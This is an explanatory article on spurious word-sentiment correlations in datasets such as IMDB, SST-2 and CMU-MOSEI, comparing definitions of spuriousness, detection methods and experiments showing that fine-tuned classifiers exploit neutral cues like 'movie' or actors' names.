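# Spurious word-sentiment correlations and the out-of-distribution test sets built to expose them

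## What is a spurious word-sentiment correlation, and where does it come from?

A spurious word-sentiment correlation is a statistical link between a word and a sentiment label that does not come from the word expressing that sentiment. The usual example is "movie" in CMU-MOSEI, a collection of about 23,000 short video clips in which people talk to a camera, mostly to give opinions. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared how often the dataset's most frequent words appear in positive and negative clips, and found "movie" more often in the negative ones. The word "movie" does not express a negative opinion, but a program that learns from these clips can improve its guesses by treating it as a negative sign. The program will then make mistakes on people who use the word in praise.

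Sentiment classification is the task of automatically deciding whether a piece of language expresses a positive or a negative opinion. Multimodal sentiment analysis does the same for video, using the words, sound and images together. In both tasks, a model learns from a training set of examples labeled by people, and its developers then measure its accuracy (the share of right answers) on a test set of examples it has not seen. Developers usually draw both sets at random from the same pool, and the test set is then called independent and identically distributed (IID). An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set follows a different distribution from the training set. In the work on sentiment words, the two distributions differ in how words are linked to labels.

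A word's link to sentiment can be measured by its word-label distribution, written φ, which is the share of examples containing the word that fall in each sentiment class. If 70 of 100 examples containing "movie" are negative and 30 are positive, φ for "movie" is (0.7, 0.3). "Terrible" has a lopsided φ too, so φ alone can't distinguish a word that expresses sentiment from one that just appears more often in one class.

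Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, argue that the standard theory of statistical learning cannot distinguish spurious from genuine associations, because under it a feature is relevant exactly when it helps predict the label. They draw the distinction from causality instead. On their account, an association is spurious when it comes from confounding, such as a common cause of word and label, rather than from a causal path between the two. This suggests a test by intervention, in which one changes the feature, leaves the rest of the text alone, and checks whether the label still applies. Replacing "movie" with "film" in a hostile review leaves it hostile, but replacing "dull" with "gripping" may not. Many words fall between these two cases, and researchers disagree about which of them to call spurious.

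A spurious correlation is a property of data. It becomes a shortcut only when a trained model uses it to make predictions, and a given model may not use many of the spurious correlations in a dataset.

### The datasets and their labels

Most of the evidence comes from four collections, three of them about films. The largest is IMDB, which holds 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. A review counts as negative if its author gave the film 4 stars or fewer out of 10, and as positive if they gave it 7 or more (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011, README of the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*). The labelled sets exclude the lukewarm reviews in between.

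SST-2 consists of single sentences taken from 10,662 snippets on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, each originally labeled with the verdict of the whole review it came from. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) used a parser to split the snippets into 11,855 sentences and had three people judge each of the 215,154 phrases in them. SST-2 is the version of this dataset included in *GLUE* (2018), a suite of nine English language-understanding tasks. It has two classes and labels only whole sentences.

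The video datasets are CMU-MOSI and its successor, CMU-MOSEI. To build CMU-MOSI, Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues (*MOSI*, 2016) cut 93 YouTube videos by 89 speakers into 2,199 clips, each with one opinion and about twelve words. Five crowd workers rated every clip from −3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive), and the label is their average rating. The dataset has little text, and only 557 of its 3,107 different words occur ten times or more.

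CMU-MOSEI is about ten times as large. *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild* (Zadeh, Liang and colleagues, 2018) describes its 23,453 sentences from 1,000 speakers, each rated by three people on the same scale. The topics are far more mixed than in the other three collections. Reviews of all kinds make up 16.2 per cent of the videos, debates 2.9 per cent and consulting 1.8 per cent, and the rest are spread thinly over about 250 subjects. The word "movie" therefore indicates a video's topic in CMU-MOSEI, so it is more likely to mislead a model there than in IMDB, where every text is about a film.

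Researchers turn the scores from −3 to +3 into classes in three ways, and Sun and colleagues report results for all three. The negative/non-negative scheme groups neutral clips with positive ones. The negative/positive scheme excludes neutral clips. The seven-class scheme rounds each average score to the nearest whole number.

| Average score of a clip | Negative/non-negative | Negative/positive | Seven classes |
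|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | negative | negative | −2 |
| −0.2 | negative | negative | 0 |
| 0 | non-negative | left out | 0 |
| +0.8 | non-negative | positive | +1 |

The choice affects φ as well as accuracy. If many of the clips with "movie" only describe a plot and score zero, they count as non-negative under one scheme and drop out under another, so the word can look like a stronger or weaker cue in the same clips. Zadeh and colleagues note that scores in CMU-MOSEI lean slightly positive, which they attribute to how people tend to give opinions online. A word unrelated to sentiment should therefore lean slightly positive too, so the right baseline is the dataset's class shares, not an even split. "Movie" leans negative, so it stands out more against that baseline.

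### How a neutral word comes to predict a label

Kaushik and colleagues report that some seemingly irrelevant words correlate with the labels in their sample of IMDB reviews, such as "horror" with negative labels and "romantic" with positive ones. The likely explanation is a common cause, the film's genre. Reviewers tend to mention the genre, and it also affects the rating if people who write on IMDB like horror films less than other films. The word and the label are then correlated, although neither causes the other. Actors can have the same effect. If reviewers name an actor they dislike and rate the film lower because of that actor, the name becomes a negative cue.

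Maas and colleagues considered a version of this problem when they built IMDB. Reviews of one film tend to have similar ratings, so they allowed no more than 30 reviews per film. They also used different films for the training and test sets, so that a model would gain little by memorising terms peculiar to a film. These measures deal with titles and characters' names but not with genre, which spans thousands of films, and they do little about actors with long careers.

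Kaushik and colleagues tested how well models can predict a review's sentiment from text that does not express it. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews with no unnecessary changes. They then deleted every passage the workers had altered from the original training reviews and trained several models on the remaining text, which fits praise about as well as complaint. On intact test reviews, a support vector machine reached 57.8 per cent accuracy, naive Bayes 59.1 and a recurrent neural network 60.2, where guessing gives 50. With 488 test reviews, a margin of eight to ten points over guessing is unlikely to be luck. Two models that start from pretrained language representations, ELMo and BERT, did no better than guessing (50.3 and 49.2 per cent). The experiment also depends on the workers having altered every passage that carried sentiment, which would be hard to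 do. It supports only the modest conclusion that some of the text that does not express a review's sentiment still predicts it.

A common cause is only one possible mechanism. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from selection bias and from features that the label itself generates. "Minutes", another word on the negative side of Kaushik and colleagues' list, may be of the last kind, with the opinion producing the word. Bored viewers count the minutes, and one crowd worker turned a favourable review unfavourable by adding that there was no reason to watch past the first ten minutes. It is debatable whether such a correlation should still be called spurious, because the word is at least a symptom of the opinion that the label records.

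Sun and colleagues attribute the correlations in CMU-MOSEI to selection bias, though they do not trace the case of "movie" to a particular step in data collection. Strictly, selection bias arises when an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both the label and the feature. For example, if people posted videos about films mainly when a film had annoyed them, and videos about phones mainly when they were pleased with their purchase, "movie" would be correlated with negative sentiment in the posted videos, even if the public judged films no more harshly than phones.

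The selection rules for CMU-MOSEI may have produced a spurious correlation of this kind. Zadeh and colleagues searched by topic, kept videos with a single speaker facing a steady camera, and required a properly punctuated transcript from the uploader. Companies have good reason to supply such transcripts for videos promoting their services, while amateur critics who supply them may be as likely to complain as to praise. If the dataset came together this way, "movie" leans negative because movie reviews are less positive than the promotional videos around them. This explanation is conjecture, but it shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a common cause from that of selection in practice, since the topic influences both the word and the opinion, and selection determines the mix of topics.

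Spurious correlations can also arise because a dataset has few speakers. In CMU-MOSI, each video supplies about 23 clips on average, so one critic who says "honestly" in every other sentence and hates the film under review can supply ten negative examples of the word. Ten occurrences are enough to put a word among the 557 most common in the dataset. *Select-Additive Learning* (Wang, Meghawat and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an invented dataset in which everyone who wears glasses is negative, so a model learns to associate glasses with negative sentiment. The paper also reports a chi-square test of the hypothesis that sentiment in CMU-MOSI is independent of the speaker's identity, which gave a p-value of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

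Wang and colleagues describe the videos as film reviews, which makes that result less surprising, because somebody who spends several minutes on one bad film will produce a run of negative clips. The test shows that the speaker's identity predicts the label, but not that favourite words carry the information, which could equally come from the face, the voice or the room. *General Debiasing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Sun, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reports a visual cue of this kind in CMU-MOSEI, where a blue background goes with positive labels. The dataset's creators warned that a model trained on few speakers may learn who is speaking instead of what the speech conveys, and they limited each speaker to between 10 and 50 sentences.

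Finally, a word can correlate with sentiment by chance. If a word unrelated to sentiment occurs in ten unrelated clips, in a dataset with two equal classes, the probability that at least eight of the clips have the same label is 112/1024, or about 11 per cent. Among a hundred such words, about eleven would therefore look like sentiment cues. For a word that occurs in fifty clips, the probability of a lean of at least 80 per cent is roughly 1 in 40,000. Chance correlations are therefore not a concern for the common words in a large dataset, but most words are not common. In CMU-MOSI, 82 per cent of the vocabulary occurs fewer than ten times, and in the larger CMU-MOSEI the figure is 85 per cent.

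### Why a random split hides the shortcut

Suppose 1,000 clips contain "movie" and 700 of them are negative. If a random split puts a fifth of all clips in the test set, about 200 of the "movie" clips will land there. About 140 of those will be negative, and that number will rarely be off by more than a dozen. The test set therefore has nearly the same φ as the training set.

Two classifiers can get the same IID score on those 200 test clips in different ways. One answers "negative" whenever a clip contains the word "movie", and is right 140 times. The other ignores the word and judges by what the speaker says about the film, but makes enough mistakes that it is also right 140 times. Both score 70 per cent. On a test set in which only 60 of the 200 clips are negative, the first falls to 30 per cent, while the second stays near 70, provided that it handles praise as well as it handles complaint.

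Real models are rarely this crude, which makes the problem worse. Standard training minimises the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the model f's prediction for the text or clip xᵢ is from its label yᵢ. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that any correlation in the pooled data can help reduce this loss, whatever its origin. The word "movie" hardly affects the prediction when the rest of the sentence is clear, but it can decide the prediction when the rest is ambiguous. In an example from Zadeh and colleagues, a speaker says "this movie was different", which is ambiguous as text but plainly negative when the speaker is seen frowning. A model that has learned to associate "movie" with negative sentiment will label the clip correctly without using the frown, and its accuracy will go up.

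So using the shortcut raises a model's score on an IID test. In experiments with planted cues, Grunenwald and colleagues compared standard training with a method meant to discard cues whose strength varies between parts of the training data. Standard training scored higher on IID data in all nine set-ups, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, so a developer who chose models by IID accuracy alone would have picked the ones with the shortcut every time. But a high IID score is not by itself evidence of a shortcut, because a model that doesn't use one would also score high.

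If a word correlates with one sentiment purely by chance, however, and the clips are independent of one another, the correlation in the training set is no guide to the test set. A model that relies on the word will do worse on the test set, as with any other overfitting. But clips are often not independent. If a dataset happens to include three speakers who are usually negative and often say "honestly", a random split of the clips puts all three speakers in both sets, and the correlation carries over. Splitting by speaker, as Wang and colleagues did in all their experiments, prevents this. Like the separation of films in IMDB, it blocks cues that belong to one speaker or one film, but not cues that the whole collection shares, such as "movie".

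Exposing the shared cues requires φ to change between training and test. A shifted test set moves φ away from the training distribution, while in a balanced one each word occurs about equally often in every class. Sun and colleagues considered collecting data without spurious correlations but judged it infeasible, because words and sentiments go together in too many ways in ordinary speech. Instead, they used simulated annealing, a search by random changes, to rearrange the clips they already had into a split where the words correlate with different sentiments in the training and test sets.

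## How can one tell which words are spurious cues?

A word can only be a spurious cue if it correlates with the label, so the search can begin by counting how often each word appears with each label. Counts alone can't separate spurious cues from genuine ones, because "terrible" and "movie" both correlate with the label. That requires a definition of spuriousness, and researchers have proposed several that classify some ordinary words differently.

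### Finding the words that correlate with a label

A common way to rank words is by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares a label's share among the examples containing a word with its share in the whole dataset:

PMI(x, y) = log( p(y|x) / p(y) )

Here p(y|x) is the share of examples containing the word x that have the label y, and is one entry of φ. If half of all clips are negative, but 60 per cent of the clips containing a particular word are negative, that word's PMI with the negative label is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about the label.

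PMI ignores the number of examples behind the share. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, point out that a strict ranking by PMI would put words that occur only once at the top, so researchers who use it have to add an arbitrary minimum frequency. They propose a significance test instead, based on the z-statistic:

z = (p(y|x) − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples containing the word, and p₀ is the share of them expected to have label y if the word carried no information. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation from p₀ in n examples, so z gives the distance between the observed share and p₀ in units of that size.

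If two classes are the same size, p₀ = 0.5. For a word that occurs in 400 clips, 60 per cent of them negative, the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, and z = 0.1/0.025 = 4. If the word occurs in only 20 clips, again 60 per cent negative, the denominator is about 0.112 and z is about 0.9, well within the range of chance. The PMI is 0.18 in both cases.

A z of 4 would be strong evidence about a word chosen in advance, but a researcher who tests every word in a dataset will find some high values by luck. At a significance level of 1 per cent, a test of 28,000 words unrelated to the label would flag about 280 of them. Gardner and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 28,000 words, this lowers the level to about 1 in 2.8 million, which requires a z of about 5. The word with z = 4 fails, because an unrelated word has a chance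 of about 1 in 30,000 of scoring that high, and a dataset of 28,000 such words would contain about one that did. A word with a 60 per cent share needs a little over 600 occurrences to pass.

The formula makes two assumptions that may not hold for sentiment data. Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one divided by the number of classes, which is right only if the classes are equally large. In a dataset where 60 per cent of clips were positive, a word with a 60 per cent positive share would have a z of 0 with the correct p₀, not 4. The formula also treats the n examples as independent, but clips cut from the same video are not. If 40 occurrences of a word in CMU-MOSI come from four speakers, the real uncertainty may be closer to that of 4 examples than of 40, and z will be too high.

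Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model judges whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). With three equal classes, p₀ was one third. A very large number of words passed even the corrected test, many more than one would expect from a PMI ranking. "Nobody", which occurs almost only in contradictions, scores high on both measures. But the words with the highest z were "for" and "to" for the neutral class and "there" for entailment. These words lean only slightly towards their class, but they are so common that chance would very rarely produce even a slight lean.

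Gardner and colleagues explain such leanings by modelling a biased data collector, who draws examples from a population in which the word is uninformative and rejects those that combine it with the "wrong" label with probability r. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share with the other label is 1/(2 − r). If the collector rejects a third of the negative examples with "amazing", 60 per cent of the remaining examples with that word are positive. Collecting more data in the same way does not change that share, but z grows with the square root of n, from 4 at 400 examples to 8 at 1,600. The number of words that pass therefore depends on a dataset's size as well as its bias. A random sample of 24 per cent of SNLI had far fewer such words than the full dataset, and for the same reason it would be unfair to compare IMDB with the much smaller CMU-MOSI by this count.

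### Which correlations count as spurious?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in tasks requiring an understanding of language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if p(y|x) is uniform over the classes for every single word x, so that only combinations of words carry information about the label. Any detectable departure from this is an artifact. They apply the idea to sentiment using the word "amazing". It usually occurs in praise, but a writer can negate it or use it sarcastically, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. On their account, the correlation reflects how often reviewers happen to use the word in a certain way. They grant that a developer who only wants accurate classifications can benefit from exploiting it. Their objection applies when a dataset is used to measure whether a machine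 understands how people express sentiment.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this puts very different words in the same category. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing", as in "the pizza was amazing", both correlate with positive labels, "pizza" only because these reviewers like it. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any using "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentence positive, whereas many replacements for "amazing" would reverse its sentiment. Eisenstein describes this second difference in causal terms, calling a label counterfactually invariant to a word if changing only that word never changes the label. The correlations to remove are those between a label and the words to which it is invariant.

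He supports the distinction with a toy grammar whose sentences consist of a subject, a form of "to be" and an adjective. The grammar may, for example, pair "pizza" with positive opinions 70 per cent of the time and "sushi" only 30 per cent. The subject then predicts the sentiment without affecting it. Evening out the pairing removes that correlation, but others can remain even if no annotator is biased. For example, positive and negative sentences may be equally common, with 5 per cent of the positive ones negating a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing") and 20 per cent of the negative ones negating a positive adjective ("wasn't great"). Positive adjectives then occur in 95 per cent of positive sentences and 20 per cent of negative ones, so a sentence with a positive adjective is positive about 83 per cent of the time. A sentence with a negation is negative 80 per cent of the time.

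Every word in the toy language would be uninformative only if speakers negated exactly half of their positive sentences and exactly half of their negative ones. Eisenstein concludes that larger grammars would almost never meet such conditions. Even in one that did, deleting "not" would still reverse the opinion. Whether a word is informative therefore does not show whether the label depends on it.

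His argument shows that departures from uniformity are not evidence of a flawed dataset. It does not quite refute Gardner and colleagues, who want a test to be demanding rather than natural. Eisenstein accepts that a model that relies on negation being rare lacks competence and may fail where negation is more common. The remaining dispute is about what a test set is for. If the aim is to predict how a classifier will do on next year's reviews, the causal distinction is more useful. "Amazing" is a fairly safe cue for that purpose, because the meanings of words change less from one collection to another than how often people praise pizza does.

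Kaushik and colleagues define a correlation as spurious if it comes from confounding, which leads to the same conclusion about "pizza". But their definition depends on where a correlation came from, which is harder to establish than invariance, which depends on what happens when the word changes. The correlation between "movie" and sentiment in CMU-MOSEI may come from how the videos were selected. Strictly speaking, that is not confounding, but it would be odd if this distinction decided whether the word is a spurious cue. A correlation can also be partly causal and partly confounded. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give an example from sentence-pair datasets, where negation affects the label but crowd workers also tend to negate a sentence when asked to contradict it.

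Joshi and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether a word is spurious with two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it with another word that fits the context would change the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example that lacks it and has a different label would produce the label in question. The name "Titanic" in a film review scores low on both. "Not" is often necessary, because removing it reverses the meaning, but far from sufficient, as "not bad" shows. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts. They admit that, read strictly, this definition makes nearly every word spurious, because some context can cancel almost any word's effect. In practice, they treat words with high sufficiency as genuine and divide the rest into irrelevant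 and necessary ones.

Applied to four words that lean towards one class, the definitions come out as follows.

| Word | Uniformity (competency problems) | Confounding | Invariance | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | artifact | genuine | genuine | often necessary, fairly sufficient |
| "movie" | artifact | spurious, if a common cause links it to the label | spurious | neither |
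| "not" | artifact | genuine, perhaps with a confounded part | genuine | often necessary, not sufficient |
| an actor's name | artifact | spurious | spurious | neither, as a rule |

Some of these entries are uncertain. "Great" also occurs in negative phrases such as "a great disappointment". Replacing "movie" with "film" doesn't affect sentiment, but replacing it with "mess" turns "what a movie" into a complaint, so whether "movie" counts as irrelevant depends on which replacements one allows. Eisenstein writes that a review's sentiment should be invariant to who is in the film, though not independent of it. But a reviewer can express an opinion by using an actor's name as a comparison. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about "Titanic", using the example of a reviewer who puts another film on a similar level.

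"Not" is the hardest of the four words to judge, and the choice of definition has practical consequences for it. Joshi and colleagues trained models on sentence pairs after balancing the labels within groups of examples, so that two features no longer predicted the label. One was an irrelevant "!!" that they had added to the end of the second sentence, and the other was a high overlap between the words of the two sentences, which is often necessary for entailment. Models trained on examples with "!!" did about as well on examples without it. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, although overlap had not predicted the label in training. By the same reasoning, a sentiment test set in which "not" occurs equally often in both classes removes a cue but also contains more sentences like "not bad", which are harder to classify. The simulated-annealing search changes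 φ for "not" in the same way as for "movie", because its objective treats all words alike.

Uniformity is the only one of the definitions that can be applied by counting alone. Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task, and the methods for sorting words support his view, since each needs a source of that knowledge.

### Sorting words by comparing matched sentences

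Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, have people label a few hundred words as genuine or spurious, then train a classifier to label the rest. They call a correlation genuine if, other things being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label, which is close to Eisenstein's criterion. Their two annotators agreed on 96 per cent of the words and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations, which suggests that the distinction is easier to apply than to define.

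The method starts from a simple sentiment classifier that gives each word a weight, and keeps the words with large weights. For every sentence containing such a word, it takes up to five words on either side, leaves the word itself out, and searches the dataset for the most similar context in a sentence that lacks the word. The language model BERT supplies the numerical representations for measuring similarity. The method then averages the difference between the two labels over all N sentences with the word:

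τ = (1/N) Σ (y − y*)

Here y is the label of the original sentence and y* is the label of its match, each either 1 or −1. In one pair from their film data, the original sentence is positive and contains "it's refreshing to see a movie that", while its match is negative and contains "it's rare to see a movie that", so the pair contributes 2 to the average for "refreshing". In another pair, the sentences containing "under the direction of spielberg" and "under the direction of kevin" are both positive, so the pair contributes 0 to the average for "spielberg". A τ far from zero suggests that the word is genuine.

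But good matches are often missing, and τ alone did not separate the words well. Wang and Culotta therefore gave their word classifier more features, such as the similarity of the closest matches and the word's original weight. They evaluated it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. To test transfer, they trained the classifier on words from one dataset and tested it on words from another for the same task, either sentiment or toxicity.

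| Dataset | Words labelled spurious / genuine | AUC within the dataset | AUC after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 / 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 119 / 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments (Wikipedia) | 40 / 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 / 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

The second column is instructive in itself. Among words with large weights in a film-review classifier, annotators judged about a third to be spurious, and among those for Kindle reviews more than half. (Wang and Culotta call the film data IMDB, but the 10,662 sentences appear to be the Rotten Tomatoes snippets behind SST-2.)

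The AUC values are well above chance but well below what one would want for cleaning a dataset without supervision. In the film data, the classifier ranks a spurious and a genuine word in the wrong order in more than one pair out of five. Transfer lowers the scores only slightly on average. Wang and Culotta write that the tweets are the exception, scoring 6 per cent worse after transfer, but their reported figures show the tweets improving by about six points and the Wikipedia comments losing about ten.

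It is also unclear how far the classifier detects causal influence. In the film data, it gave more weight to the average similarity of the matches (a coefficient of 1.3) than to τ (0.8). It may partly have learned that sentiment words occur in stock phrases, for which close matches are easy to find. A method that gives each word a single label also can't handle words whose role varies. Wang and Culotta's example is "joke", which is positive in a sentence about someone who tells funny jokes and negative in "this movie is a joke".

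### Automated discovery

Later methods try to do without hand-labelled words. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) start from the trained model instead of the data. They use BERT's attention scores, which indicate how heavily the model weights each word when forming its representation of a sentence, to list the words that matter most for its predictions. They then compare the lists for two datasets, on the assumption that a genuine cue like "good" matters everywhere, while a spurious one like "Spielberg" matters only for films. This wrongly flags words like "delicious", which are genuine cues but belong to one subject. Finally, they replace each flagged word with synonyms and continue to treat it as spurious only if the model's accuracy changes.

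Three crowd workers checked each of the top 50 suspected words by answering whether it determined the sentiment of the sentences it came from. They confirmed 100 per cent of the words as spurious for Amazon reviews of kitchen goods, 56 per cent for Yelp and 32 per cent for the film reviews in SST-2. The kitchen reviews were an easy case. Their list was full of product and brand names such as "Pyrex", and 78 per cent of the suspected words were already spurious before the method compared datasets. Even some confirmed words are doubtful. "Recycled" is on the SST-2 list, although critics who call a plot recycled usually mean it as criticism.

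Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) object that comparing datasets only works if one of them lacks the cue, which is rarely the case when the datasets share annotation methods. Their pipeline, UNMASK, has a large language model read batches of training examples without labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. A pattern can be a list of words, a length, or a comparison between two sentences. UNMASK runs every program on 5,000 training examples and tests for a correlation with each label. It corrects for multiple tests by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the flagged patterns, which is less strict than Bonferroni's limit on the chance of any false alarm. The correlation must then appear again in held-out examples.

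The next stage tests whether a trained classifier uses the pattern. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and a different model checks that the label still applies. Ravuru and Srivastava count the pattern as exploited if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by at least three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

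On MNLI, a dataset of the same kind as SNLI, the pipeline reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns, including word overlap and negation, which earlier researchers had found by hand. BERT exploited nine of the ten, and RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining, exploited only six. The test did not show that either model exploited the most strongly correlated pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, but it used just 27 edited pairs, too few to rule out a real effect. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa on other patterns is stronger evidence that a model may not exploit every correlation in its training data, since both models learned from the same data.

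On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, UNMASK's ten patterns included terms for six of the eight demographic groups marked in the dataset. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and named none of the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava also used each list to retrain BERT's final layer on balanced data. Accuracy on the group that the model classified worst was 71.8 per cent with UNMASK's patterns and 64.8 with PMI's words, or 68.2 if the words also had to pass UNMASK's statistical checks. Under another debiasing method, PMI did better than UNMASK, at 69.3 per cent to 66.0, so the better list of cues did not always produce the better classifier.

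UNMASK's list for CivilComments also contains "idiot" and "stupid", and removing such words had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Yet an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. The editing test can show that a model depends on a word but not that the word is spurious, so the pipeline relies on the language model's initial judgment that a pattern is superficial.

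The sentiment results show the same difficulty. All ten patterns that UNMASK selected for each of IMDB and SST-2 are evaluative language, such as "superb", "worst" or "not enough". There were enough texts to test eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2, and BERT exploited none of them. The average change in probability was 0.7 percentage points on IMDB and 0.3 on SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because sentiment words are how a text expresses its label, and they take it as a sign that the test works. A safer conclusion is that BERT's prediction hardly moves when an edit replaces "terrible" with something equally hostile, at least in the one training run they tried.

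UNMASK's result of zero exploited patterns is not evidence that BERT ignores neutral words like "movie", because it never tested them. UNMASK keeps only the ten highest-scoring patterns, and in sentiment data those will be words that express sentiment, since they have the strongest correlations.

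## Do trained classifiers use these words?

A model may ignore a correlation in its training data, and an ordinary test set can help show whether it does. Ravuru and Srivastava take examples where a cue appears without its usual label and measure how often the model predicts that label anyway. Suppose "movie" usually appears in negative clips, and a classifier mislabels as negative 30 per cent of the positive clips that contain it but only 15 per cent of the other positive clips. The gap suggests that the classifier uses "movie" as a shortcut, but the clips with "movie" might also be harder to judge, for instance if film critics are more often sarcastic. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the check only to choose cues for a proper experiment. Other researchers have controlled how often a word appears with a label in the training data, or altered a trained network and recorded how its predictions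 changed.

### Stop words and nearest neighbours

Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, studied stop words, common words such as "and", "of" and "the" that ought to carry little sentiment. They kept only the stop words in each text, shuffled them and trained BERT on the result. The model reached 68.7 per cent accuracy on IMDB, 60.3 on SST-2 and 77.3 on Yelp, compared with 94.2, 92.4 and 97.6 with the full text. The two classes were equal in size, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

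Kaushik and colleagues had found that BERT did no better than guessing on reviews with their sentiment-bearing passages removed, but they trained it on far fewer reviews. The stop-word list that Liusie and colleagues used, from the software library NLTK, includes "not", "no" and "very", which can easily affect a review's sentiment.

These figures show that BERT can learn the correlation when it has nothing else to learn from. To find out whether models also learn it from normal text, Liusie and colleagues trained them on intact IMDB reviews and tested them on shuffled stop words. BERT classified 57.7 per cent correctly, and a network of the same design without pretraining classified 60.0 per cent correctly. The test set had 25,000 reviews, so neither result is luck. But the models may have used the stop words only because the test inputs contained no better evidence of sentiment.

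Liusie and colleagues also tested the models on complete texts. They ranked tweets by how closely their stop words matched those of positive IMDB reviews, and compared this ranking with the sentiment the models assigned to the full tweets. The predictions of the network without pretraining followed the ranking clearly, while BERT's followed it only mildly. BERT was also more accurate on the tweets, with 71.2 per cent against 59.1 per cent. They conclude that the stop-word bias lowers accuracy on new data. Their evidence does not establish this, because a network without pretraining has also learned much less about words that are rare in film reviews, which could explain its lower accuracy.

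BERT's mild bias suggested that pretraining protects a model from such cues, but later experiments with stronger correlations showed limits to that protection. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, give the example of "performances", which occurs so often in praise that a classifier may misread "lackluster performances" as positive. For their main experiment, they filtered Amazon reviews so that "movie" correlated with negative labels and "book" with positive ones, then fine-tuned RoBERTa, another pretrained model, on the filtered reviews.

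A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which act as coordinates that place similar words close together. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards, they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted". The neighbours of "book" changed from words like "store" and "library" to words like "perfect" and "remarkable". Chew and colleagues also scored how much fine-tuning changed the predicted sentiment of a word's 100 nearest neighbours. The score for "movie" was 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. For "film", whose link to the labels they had not manipulated, it was 0.03 in both cases.

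The model scored 95.7 per cent on test reviews with the same bias, but only 53.3 per cent on a harder set in which every review contained at least one of the two words and the bias no longer helped. A model trained on unfiltered reviews scored 95.6 per cent on the harder set. So a pretrained model will rely heavily on a word like "movie" if the correlation in its training data is strong enough.

The movement of the words, which Chew and colleagues regard as the heart of the problem, may be more of a symptom. The classifier computes its prediction from these representations, so words that it treats as negative are likely to end up near each other. One of their own results also suggests this. When they froze the language model, so that no word could move, and trained only the classifying layer on top, accuracy was still 12.2 points lower on the harder test set than on the biased one.

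Similar movement occurred without any filtering. In SST-2, where "spielberg" occurs mostly in positive sentences, its neighbours changed from words with similar spellings, such as "spiel" and "spiegel", to "exquisite" and "remarkable". This suggests that a correlation already present in a standard dataset can affect a fine-tuned model. But the analysis feeds each word to the model on its own, so it doesn't show how much the word matters in a full sentence.

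### Planting actors in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, measured the effect of a neutral cue in context. They used a name-recognition program to find the actors in IMDB reviews, and cut each review to two sentences, around an actor's name where possible. In a small share of the 24,862 training reviews, they then replaced the actor's name with one of two others. The "good" actor's name appeared only in positive reviews, and the "bad" actor's only in negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily and matched each replacement to the original actor's gender.

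They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on these reviews. They then tested it on three versions of about 10,000 other reviews, one with the original name, one with the "good" actor's name and one with the "bad" actor's name. Only the name changed between versions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the name. The results below are averages over four models, each trained with its own pair of actors. The planted names appeared in 0.3 per cent of the training reviews.

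| Test reviews | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

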